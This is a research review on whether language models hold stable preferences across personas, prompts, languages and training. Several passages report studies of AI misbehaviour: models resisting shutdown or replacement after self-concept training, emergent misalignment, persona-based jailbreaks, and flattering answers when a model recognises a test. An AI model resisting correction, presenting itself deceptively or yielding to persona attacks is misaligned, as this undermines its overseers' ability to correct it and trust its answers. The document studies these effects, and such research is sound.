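Contreras provides a partial counterexample to Meyer and colleagues' account, using 25 mostly recent models. On the BFI-44, a Big Five questionnaire with forward and reverse-keyed items, alpha was between 0.72 and 0.80 for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Extraversion fits the account much better. Its forward items alone had an alpha of 0.93, but adding the reverse-keyed items reduced this to 0.17.

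### A shared trait would not show up as variance

The 81–90% describes only differences between models. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, bias would account for 100% of the differences. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models and found that differences between them explained only 3% of the variance in Big Five scores. It also found that models shifted towards socially desirable traits after they were trained as assistants. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, a shift of this kind belongs to $\theta$, not $b$, because its direction depends on the item's key.

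Meyer and colleagues' data give some evidence against a strong shared profile in their panel. If the models were all highly agreeable, their trait estimates should cluster well above the midpoint, but they cluster near it on every trait. Part of this clustering is an artefact of the scale, which stops at 5. A model with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of 1.5 would give forward items a 6 if it could, but has to give them a 5. It gives reverse items a 3, so its estimated trait level is 4 instead of 4.5.

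The bias estimate can also reflect the content of the statements. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025) criticises the "mirror assumption" that rejecting a statement means accepting its opposite. A person of average height can truthfully reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". If that person answers 2 to each, the formula gives a bias of −1. A model might similarly reject both "I like to go to parties" and a statement about preferring quiet evenings at home, because it does neither. Such answers can't explain the constant responders, but they could explain some of the differences in $\hat b$ between models that answer as an AI and models that answer as a person would.

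With a very different set of items, models clearly differ in content as well as habit. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive or how masculine each word is. They split each rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on repetition $k$ into

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

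where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ the models' consensus about the word, $\beta_j$ the model's general bias and $\iota_{ij}$ its particular view of that word. Consensus explained 32.1% of the variance on average, and particular views 16.9%. Those views formed a pattern. A model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from another model's. Many of these ratings are closer to knowledge of words than to preferences, though. On positivity, perhaps the most relevant scale, particular views explained only 4.8%.

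This becomes a test for a preference core if we replace the ten models with ten contexts of one model. The consensus $\tau_i$ is then the additive core, and $\beta_j$ is the response bias in each context. Subtracting each context's average rating removes any bias that affects all items equally.

Reverse-scoring first would undo this protection. If a model adds 0.8 to every rating in every persona, reverse-scoring leaves the forward items 0.8 too high and the reverse items 0.8 too low. This pattern would appear in every persona and look like a core. Pairwise choices have the same problem if researchers randomise the order of each pair only once and reuse that order in every persona.

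### What swapping the options can rescue

Position bias remains large in some recent models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models judged which of two summaries was better. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position again, and so reversed its verdict, on 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%.

The Thurstonian model shows what averaging over both orders does to such a bias. Let $g$ be the difference in utility between options $x$ and $y$, and $c$ the bonus that an option gets for being "A", both in units of $s$, the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. The average probability of choosing $x$ over the two orders is

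$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(g+c)+\Phi(g-c)\big]$$

With $c = 1$, this gives:

| Utility gap $g$ | $x$ shown as "A" | $x$ shown as "B" | Average | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 62% | 69% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

The average is above 50% whenever $x$ has the higher utility, so balancing the order preserves the direction of every preference. But it makes weak preferences look weaker than they are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* likewise finds that position bias mostly affects choices between options of similar utility. Okada and colleagues matched the options on desirability, which addresses a different problem.

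A strong enough bias can hide a preference. With $c = 5$ and a utility gap of 1, the average is 50.002%, which no realistic number of repetitions could distinguish from indifference. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. It may have been indifferent at $3,000, or it may have had a mild preference that was weaker than its bias toward "A".

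Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found cases where indifference seems a poor explanation. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no correct answer, 40 times each, and swapped the order of the options in half the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 trials, which averages to a neutral 0.5 because each option was "B" half the time. Through a subscription command-line client, it favoured the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. This fell to 39% through the developer interface and to 22% with reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 100% through a restricted client to 22% with reasoning, and its choices became much more decisive. A model that picked letters at random would favour the same one in both orders on about 34% of the dilemmas, so only the 61% and the 100% are clear signs of a preference for a letter.

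Changing the client can also change the system prompt, and Won and colleagues showed that adding a system prompt by itself shifted Opus's choices. The decisive answers may therefore partly reflect new preferences rather than ones the letter habit had hidden. They don't claim that the answers with reasoning are the true ones. They recommend reporting the share of items with a fixed letter next to any measure of how decisive a model is, and treating a low value as uninterpretable until the analyst has ruled out a fixed letter.

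To test for a preference core, the analyst should calculate that share separately for every persona and language. Suppose a model always answers "B" as the slacker but chooses by content as the Assistant. If each pair of options is shown in both orders and the results are averaged, the slacker's utilities will be flat, and their correlation with the Assistant's will be close to zero. The slacker may not share the Assistant's preferences, or the letter habit may be hiding them. Averaging over the two orders discards information that could help tell which.

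## Does the dominant factor reflect values or an assistant-style default?

Suppose a model's preferences survive every check for response bias. It picks harmless tasks over harmful ones in six languages and under fifty wordings, whichever letter labels them. The model may have a value system that shapes all its choices. Alternatively, its training as an assistant may have taught it how an assistant should come across, so that its answers follow whatever reflects well on it. Or the pattern may be a mixture of the two. These readings predict different things when the circumstances change:

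| What changes | Common values | Trained self-presentation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persona | Preferences keep their direction in every character | They fade once the model stops answering as the Assistant | Some survive and some don't |
| The options become equally flattering | Choices still follow the content | Choices become nearly even or erratic | Preferences shrink but keep their direction |
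| The model has had no assistant training | Much of the pattern is already there | The pattern is absent | A weaker version is there |

The last row is the least decisive. A pattern that appears only after assistant training could reflect either values or a way of presenting oneself, because that training could instil both.

### What separates fifty models

Plisiecki and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what a model's questionnaire answers have in common. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion regulation, symptoms of mental illness and well-being, presenting one item at a time. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, standardised the scores across models and ran PCA. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance between models, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, the first component would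 explain about 8% by chance in a sample of 50 models, so the models clearly differ along some broad dimension.

Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the component at more than 0.5 in absolute value. Some of the strongest correlations were with a measure of empathy (0.95) and the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (0.91), which psychologists use to detect people who describe themselves too favourably. Models from the same company could score very differently on the component. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5, while the range across all 50 models was −10.3 to 8.1.

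To interpret the component, the team compared three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire. In the human-simulation prompt, they told it to answer as a typical human would, not as an AI. In the third, they asked it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own processing came closest to the human experience in the question.

If models differ mainly in how readily they attribute experiences to themselves, they should differ less when they describe someone else. The typical variance between models did fall by 61% under human simulation. Under the third prompt it rose by 20%, and the first component explained 41.3%. For each item $i$, Plisiecki and colleagues then calculated

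$$\pi_i = \frac{\text{variance between models under the neutral prompt}}{\text{variance between models under human simulation}}$$

Items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy had some of the highest ratios, as did an item about persisting until a task is finished. The team averaged each model's neutral answers over all items with a ratio above 1, giving more weight to items with higher ratios. This average had a correlation of 0.864 with the first component.

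That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both scores come from the same answers, as the paper acknowledges. The typical ratio is about 2.5, so the average probably includes most of the items, and the team added up the ratings without reversing any. A model that rated everything highly would therefore get a high average whatever the items were about, so a tendency to agree could produce much of the correlation.

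Human ratings provide a more independent check. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and the team could match 289 of them to the models' answers. For each item, the team correlated the models' answers with the models' scores on the component. These correlations tended to be higher for items about inner life (*r* = 0.225) and lower for items that make the respondent look good (*r* = −0.385). Both associations remained in a regression on all six properties, with standardised coefficients of 0.233 and −0.406, while the confidence intervals for the other four properties included zero. Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variance in these correlations across items, not 22.1% of the differences between models.

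An item about overwhelming emotions is at one extreme of the component and an item about being hurt by criticism is at the other, which may be partly due to the answer scales. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations, including the one about criticism, come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose standard form numbers answers from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the team kept that numbering, models with high component scores agreed with both statements. These models also tended to reject a statement about usually remaining calm, so the component isn't purely a habit of agreeing.

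The dimension is most naturally described as running from models that claim a rich and often troubled human inner life to models that deny having one and come across as even-tempered. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that it emerges from assistant training, because companies may train models to be agreeable and not to pass themselves off as human. They also doubt that anyone is aiming for a particular position, because models from the same company differ widely. They can't test whether assistant training is the source because every model in their sample has had it.

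The component captures differences between models, so it can't show a default that all 50 models share. The team also dropped items on which every model in the analysis gave the same answer. The finding is good evidence that self-presentation explains some of the differences between models, but very weak evidence that it explains what any one model prefers.

### Models give more flattering answers when they recognise a test

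Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, studied earlier models. They gave GPT-4 a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, each in a new conversation, and varied only the batch size. When the batches grew from 1 item to 20, agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. With batches of 10, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

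A larger batch makes it easier for a model to tell what the questions are for. From five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, its answers to questions asked one at a time shifted about as much as they did in batches of five. The effect therefore doesn't require the model to see several items or its own earlier answers. Reversing the wording of every item halved the shift, from about 0.8 points to 0.4, so a habit of agreeing can't explain all of it.

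This is what the self-presentation reading predicts, since the statements stayed the same and only the apparent purpose changed. But when GPT-4 saw one item at a time, it averaged between 2.87 and 3.31 on four of the five traits, close to the midpoint of 3, so the experiment didn't reveal a different set of true preferences. GPT-4 may have had no settled answer to an isolated statement, and taken on a definite character only when the context called for a self-description.

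These results also affect how to interpret Plisiecki and colleagues' neutral condition. Its prompt announced a psychometric questionnaire, which alone may have led some models, but not others, to give desirable answers. Indirect questions partly avoid this problem. Ye and colleagues' review describes evidence that models avoid endorsing less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but reveal them when the prompt sets up a concrete situation.

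### The Assistant as a direction in the network

Questionnaires record only how a model describes itself. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers looked for the default character in the activations of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They extracted a vector for each role in four steps:

1. Write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost.
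2. Combine each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gives 1,200 answers per role.
3. Have another language model judge how fully each answer adopts the role, and discard the answers that don't.
4. Average the activations in a middle layer over the remaining answers.

A role could get two vectors if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes played it while still calling itself an AI. Four components explained 70% of the variance between the vectors in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

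The leading component was much the same in all three models. It ran from bards, ghosts and wanderers at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, and the roles' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between models. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from one edge of the roles' range on this component, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine. The researchers concluded that the leading component roughly measures closeness to the Assistant. They also defined an "Assistant Axis" directly, as the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the leading component was more than 0.71 in the middle layer.

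Most of this structure predates assistant training. When the researchers ran Gemma 2's base model, the network before that training, on the same text, its first component had a cosine of 0.93 with the trained model's. Because the trained model had written that text, the result shows that the base model already distinguishes these characters, but not that it would adopt the Assistant by default. The researchers also *steered* two base models by adding a direction to their activations while they generated text. Steered towards the Assistant, the models completed the phrase "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer religious callings. The Assistant seems to be built largely from helpful human characters in the original training text.

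Steering the trained models away from the Assistant also made them more willing to drop their identity as an AI. Qwen, playing a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. Steering the models towards the Assistant made them less likely to comply with harmful requests from users who had assigned them a harmful persona. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests with no persona. In Qwen and Llama, stopping activations from falling below a typical value on the axis reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

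So closeness to the Assistant does affect a model's willingness to help with harm, which is something like a preference. But the axis mainly reflects which character is answering rather than what that character prefers. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon. Across role prompts, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

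The models moved along the axis even without a persona prompt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing kept them close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, which makes the default an unstable basis for a preference core.

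The default also varies with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted an Assistant direction from Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.378 to 0.911. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the languages share part of the direction. But in languages with less training data, the model's default state was further from the helpful end. Steering against a language's own direction also made persona-based attacks more effective than steering against the English one. If the Assistant is the source of a model's stable preferences, they may be less stable in those languages.

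### Preferences can follow from self-description

The self-presentation reading assumes that what a model says about itself can differ from what it prefers. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found that changing how a model describes itself can also change its preferences. They trained five open-weight models to define "I" as one of five things: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. For each definition, they used 1,200 short dialogues about what counts as the same self and when that self ends. Another language model checked that none of the dialogues expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

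The team then described a maintainer who wants to end one of these five things permanently and leave the others as they are. The trained models rejected the loss of whatever they had learned to call "I" more often than the original models did:

| "I" refers to | Increase in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The running process | 52 |
| The weights | 45 |
| The model family | 27 |
| The preferences | 24 |
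| The goal | 8 |

Resistance to the other changes fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the training didn't simply make the models more resistant to change in general. Their answers were also consistent with the definitions. Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over, but only 18% of the time when an unrelated system would. The original models approved 47% and 58% of the time in the same two scenarios.

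Self-description therefore affects a model's choices, at least those about its own continuation. Hao and Ho didn't test whether it also affects preferences between ordinary tasks, and all the choices were hypothetical. The definitions may also be less neutral than they seem. "You end when this process ends" expresses no preference, but characters in human writing usually don't want to end, and a network that has learned to continue such writing could add that preference itself.

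### A trained default might be the model's values

Marks and colleagues would expect this result. In their persona selection model, training on an answer changes how the network represents the Assistant, and the Assistant's traits then largely determine how it behaves. One of their main examples is *emergent misalignment*, in which models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also begin to say in unrelated conversations that they want to harm people. This doesn't happen if the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. If training had only taught a superficial habit of writing bad code, the effect shouldn't spread to other topics or depend on why the user wanted the code, but both would follow from a change in how the network represents the Assistant.

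A defender of the values reading can therefore accept that the default comes from training but deny that it is mere presentation. People get many of their values from their upbringing, and we don't call someone's honesty fake because their parents taught it. If a trained default determines which tasks the model chooses, and carries over to situations that the training didn't cover, it may be what we mean by the model's values. The coin-flip experiment supports this view because the tilt towards the preferred task appeared in the user's message, where the Assistant wasn't presenting itself to anyone.

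This is a good reply, and it shows that "trained" and "valued" aren't opposites. It has three limits, though.

Only the parts of the assistant-style default that govern a model's choices count as its values. If a model describes itself as curious but always picks the most routine task, curiosity is part of its self-description but not one of its values.

It also attributes the values to the Assistant. If another character chooses differently, as the evil persona does in Gemma, the Assistant's values are not a preference core for the whole model. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the network generates, which would produce a partial core. But they also describe other explanations of the coin-flip result, including one in which the network itself has acquired the preferences.

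Finally, wanting to look good is also a preference, but a different one from wanting to avoid harm. A model with either preference would refuse to write a threatening letter. If the people judging the answer approved of the letter, only the model that wanted to avoid harm would still refuse. Training can also widen the gap between how a model presents itself and its character. Marks and colleagues warn that a model trained to deny having moral status might come to represent the Assistant as believing that it has moral status and lying about it.

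### Comparisons that would separate the readings

One approach is to measure how much of the agreement between personas comes from desirability. Suppose people rate how good each task makes the respondent look. If the utilities of personas $a$ and $b$ correlate at $r_{ab}$, and their correlations with the desirability ratings are $r_{ad}$ and $r_{bd}$, the correlation that remains after accounting for desirability is

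$$r_{ab\cdot d} = \frac{r_{ab}-r_{ad}\,r_{bd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ad}^2)(1-r_{bd}^2)}}$$

If the personas correlate with each other at 0.4 and each correlates with desirability at 0.6, controlling for desirability reduces the correlation between them to 0.06. If each correlates with desirability at 0.2 instead, the correlation between them is still 0.38, so almost all the agreement has some other source.

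Harmless tasks usually look better than harmful ones, so removing desirability with this calculation may also remove a real aversion to harm. To separate the two, the researcher needs tasks on which they conflict. An insulting limerick that a friend has requested for his own birthday looks bad but is harmless. A stirring speech for a charity that wastes its donations looks admirable but does some harm. A model should prefer the limerick if its choices reflect an aversion to harm, and the speech if they reflect desirability.

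The Assistant could also be given the instructions that Okada and colleagues used for their personas, to answer honestly or to make a good impression. If its choices shift when it is asked to impress, its honest answers weren't already as flattering as possible. If they don't shift, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have been presenting itself favourably all along. Adding an instruction to make a bad impression wouldn't help much, since a model with firm values could follow that too. Telling the model in some trials that the evaluators admire ruthlessness would be more informative. That prompt doesn't instruct the model to choose differently, so a change in its choices would suggest that it was choosing for approval.

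The most direct comparison would measure several personas at several stages of training. Plisiecki and colleagues recommend studying open models whose developers have kept checkpoints (copies saved during training). A researcher could fit utilities at each checkpoint for the Assistant, the mathematician and a cruel character. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the early checkpoints would need a completion task like the coin flip. If assistant training shapes only the Assistant character, its utilities should change while those of the other two stay roughly the same. If the training gives the whole network new values, all three sets of utilities should move in the same direction.

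## Does a fitted core predict choices in contexts it has not seen?

A good estimate of a model's stable preferences should predict what the model will choose under a new persona, wording or language, whether those preferences are values or a trained default. A close fit to the contexts used for the estimate is weak evidence that it will predict choices in new ones. The average profile includes each of those contexts, so each one correlates with the average even when the contexts have nothing in common. With $k$ uncorrelated contexts, that correlation is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.38 for seven. If the analyst leaves one of these uncorrelated contexts out of the average, its correlation with the average falls to zero.

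The gap remains when the contexts do share something. If every pair of standardised contexts correlates at $r$, a context's correlation with an average that includes it, and with the average of the other contexts, is

$$r_{\text{in}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}, \qquad r_{\text{out}} = r\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{1+(k-2)r}}$$

With seven contexts and $r = 0.2$, these are 0.56 and 0.35. Gilg and colleagues tested seven personas on Gemma. If the mean correlation between those personas is 0.1 to 0.3, which is a plausible guess, the average of six should correlate with a typical seventh at about 0.20 to 0.46. Adding more personas of the same kind would help only a little, because $r_{\text{out}}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{r}$.

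### Leaving out each context in turn

The invented example with the Assistant, the mathematician and the evil persona shows how badly this can go. The table uses the average of two contexts to predict the third. Besides the correlation, it gives a measure called $Q^2$:

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the actual utility of task $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted utility. A perfect prediction scores 1. Predicting zero for every task, which means no preference between them, scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

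| Context left out | Predicted utilities (proof, story, summary, harmful request) | Correlation | $Q^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2, 1, −0.5, −2.5 | −0.67 | −2.04 |
| Mathematician | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Assistant | 1, 0, −1.5, 0.5 | −0.07 | −0.32 |

One component explains 75% of this table, but averaging any two contexts predicts the third no better than assuming the third has no preferences. The component fits well because it gives the evil persona a negative weight, and the analyst can learn that weight only from that persona's choices.

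Even a single adjustment fitted to the target can hide the failure. For the evil persona, the best-fitting multiplier for the prediction is −0.74, which reverses its sign and raises $Q^2$ from −2.04 to 0.45. The adjusted prediction is useful, but it is evidence for a shared axis rather than a core. To test for a core, the analyst has to fix the multiplier in advance or at least require it to be positive.

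Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables of a model's outputs for many prompts and responses have approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt from a linear combination of the model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. This suggests that a model's outputs in a new context may often be a combination of its outputs in old ones. But the weights in that combination can be negative, so a model with this low-rank structure could still completely reverse its preferences in a new context.

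Rankings shared by all the fitted contexts may also fail to hold in a new one. The Assistant and the mathematician agree on five of the six pairs of tasks, but the evil persona keeps only two of those five rankings. An analyst who had seen only the first two contexts would have reported a core of five rankings instead of two.

### What a fair test needs

The analyst should leave whole contexts out of the fit, along with any data that would reveal the choices made in them. If the data include ten wordings of a mathematician prompt, all ten must be left out. Similar personas cause the same problem. For example, Gilg and colleagues' Aura persona is easy to predict from a set that includes the similar poet persona. The analyst also has to choose the number of factors, their signs and the items without using data from the held-out context.

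Repeated questions can also leak between training and test data. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, asked models about some scenarios ten times and kept all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split. In separate preference tests, they also checked the effect of removing training questions with the same payoffs as the test questions.

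The analyst should then compare the prediction with baselines. The average profile is the obvious one, but copying the most similar context can be much better. In the example, the Assistant's utilities predict the mathematician's at 0.64, compared with 0.19 for the average profile. The analyst should use the prompts to choose the most similar context, because using the held-out answers would be another leak.

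The content of the items may also be enough to predict choices. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a predictor on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a task is about. It predicted Gemma's utilities less accurately than a predictor trained on Gemma's own activations. For personas, the prompt alone may also be enough. If it describes a character who loves proofs, anyone can predict that the character will choose proofs, so a core has to improve on predictions made from the prompt.

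Noise in the held-out utilities limits how accurately they can be predicted. If their reliability is 0.64, even the true utilities would correlate with the measured ones at only $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, and the highest achievable $Q^2$ would be 0.64. A correlation of 0.4 would then be half the maximum. The Assistant's utilities in Gemma have a reliability of about 0.975, so the maximum correlation is about 0.99 and a correlation of 0.4 would be a clear failure.

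### New pairs in an old context

Most published predictions are for new pairs of options under the same prompt, which is much easier than predicting choices in a new context. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of such choices. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that even a good fit would hold only for the items and prompts tested.

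A single ranking may not be the best predictor of new pairs either. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, such as choosing the funnier joke or deciding whom a runaway car should hit. They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

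In the mixture model, the language model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ at each comparison. It then picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise tends to choose the option with the higher score $\theta$ in that ranking. When Chawla and colleagues held out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted the held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking in most cases.

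Several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values, though Chawla and colleagues describe the result as a "parliament of thoughts". The mixture also helped with factual questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among US cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver's population.

The mixture suggests that a new prompt might leave the rankings unchanged and alter only how often the model uses each one. Testing this hypothesis would require fitting the rankings in some contexts and estimating only the weights $\pi_k$ in another. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings of each question, but they held out pairs rather than wordings.

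### New wordings and new tasks

A simple test would be to fit a ranking to the choices made under 40 of the 50 wordings that Blumer and colleagues used, then predict the choices under the other ten. The predictions should be better for names than for numbers, because the strength of the number preferences varied more from one wording to another.

A more demanding test is to place the same choice within a different writing task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings in any two of these contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, so the ranking in one context would predict the ranking in another very well overall.

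Within a single subject, the prediction would often be worse. For outcomes about human lives, the two least similar contexts correlated at 0.71 on average across models, and at 0.42 for Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none when no purpose was stated. The overall correlation hides such changes because the models rank nuclear war as worse than owing a dollar in every context. A held-out test should therefore report results within each subject as well as across all of them.

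Ratios between utilities were less stable than rankings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, while the ratios in two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. A core that predicts rankings in a new context may therefore not predict utility ratios there.

Trhlik and colleagues also checked that these changes exceeded the effect of rewording. In a related experiment on Llama 3.3 70B's preferences between countries, 37% of comparisons between contexts showed a significant change, compared with 10% of paraphrase tests. A core's success in predicting choices across paraphrases is therefore poor evidence that it will predict choices in a new task.

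Abels and colleagues tested prediction across games. They gave three open models 24 personas, each defined by how much it should care about its own money, its partner's money, inequality and the environment. Each persona played three games with a scripted partner. In one, players contribute to a public good, in another they contribute to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out. For each persona, the team estimated four preference weights from one game, along with tendencies such as short-sighted planning and random errors. They then used these estimates to predict the persona's choices in another game without refitting anything.

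These predictions usually matched or beat those of a perfect planner with the preferences stated in the persona prompt. But some of the fitted model's advantage comes from accounting for how erratic the language model is, since the perfect planner almost never makes an unexpected choice. A fairer comparison would use a planner with the stated preferences and the same error rates as the fitted model. The team made a similar comparison within each game, and the fitted preferences still predicted better, though by a smaller margin. They did not make this comparison between games.

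The weights themselves changed considerably between games. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the loss-prevention game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Weights estimated from one-off preference tests carried over less well than weights estimated from another game. Each comparison uses the same persona in different situations, so these results don't show that anything carries over from one persona to another.

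### New languages and new models

The correlations that Huang, Lu and Cai found between moral judgments in six languages allow a rough forecast of how well a model's judgments in some languages predict its judgments in another. If every pair of languages correlated at the average of 0.88, the mean judgment in five languages would correlate with judgments in the sixth at about 0.93. But another model's judgments in that sixth language would correlate with them at 0.81, so an analyst could get most of that accuracy without testing the model in any language.

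A preference core belongs to one model, so it may predict that model's answers to a new wording but fail on another model. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that the choice of model affected preferences about air travel, restaurants and products more than the wording of the prompt did.

Some regularities extend to new models. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often they did so in others. After both rates were transformed with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$, the points for different models lay close to one line, which explained at least 90% of the variance in the main set of 14 pairs of subjects. When they fitted the line without one model and used it to predict that model,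 the median share of variance explained was still 94% for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe answers. These are rates of behaviour after training, not preferences, but the drop for unsafe answers shows why the held-out figure is the one to report.

### Do the effects of a persona carry over?

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind. It covered 57 persona attributes, such as age, religious belief and tolerance for risk, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a further-trained version of it. The models read a short persona statement and a question, then chose between A and B.

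The effect of an attribute is the change in the log odds of answering A when one value of the attribute replaces another:

$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid v_1)}{p(B \mid v_1)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid v_2)}{p(B \mid v_2)}$$

If a risk-loving persona chooses A with probability 0.8 and a cautious one chooses it with probability 0.5, the effect in log-odds is 1.39 − 0 = 1.39.

Zhou and colleagues first asked whether the effects in a base model predict the effects after training. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number, which they call shared scaling. A richer rule has a separate multiplier, or *gain*, for each attribute in each of three types of question, 171 in all. They fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Predicting that the persona makes no difference would give a $Q^2$ of 0.

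Shared scaling alone reached a $Q^2$ of 0.62 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Using separate scaling factors raised $Q^2$ by 0.031 in OLMo-3, which reduced the typical error in log odds by about 4%, from 1.054 to 1.010. It raised $Q^2$ by 0.0128 in Qwen2.5, and the improvements in the other five pairs were not statistically clear. So training changes some persona effects more than others in a way that extends to new questions, but the predictable part of this difference is small.

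The team then used the gains from one pair of models to predict another pair, adjusting only the overall size of the gains. Of the 42 transfers, 40 predicted worse than shared scaling, 29 of them significantly. OLMo-3's own gains improved its predictions by 3.10 points, while gains from other pairs worsened them by 1.8 points on average. Errors in estimating the gains seem to explain only a small part of this decline.

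A more flexible version fitted two numbers to the target, so it could ignore the borrowed pattern entirely. The significant losses disappeared, but the median benefit over shared scaling was only 0.03 points. Fitting to the target accounted for nearly all of the final accuracy, which could be mistaken for successful transfer if reported alone.

### The cost of rewording

Changing the prompt of the same models gave mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompt and described the persona in the third person, refitted gains beat reused ones in all six pairs tested. They also tried a version that needs no base model. For each trained model, they took the persona effects under the old wording and predicted the effects on the same questions under the new one. The $Q^2$ values for three of the six models were:

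| Model | Old effects unchanged | With one multiplier | With refitted gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Refitting the effects worked significantly better than reusing them unchanged in all six models. But with a single multiplier, the old effects still scored 0.70 to 0.82 in every model (middle column). Qwen3 scored poorly without the multiplier almost entirely because its effects changed in strength, so most of the pattern stayed the same after the rewording.

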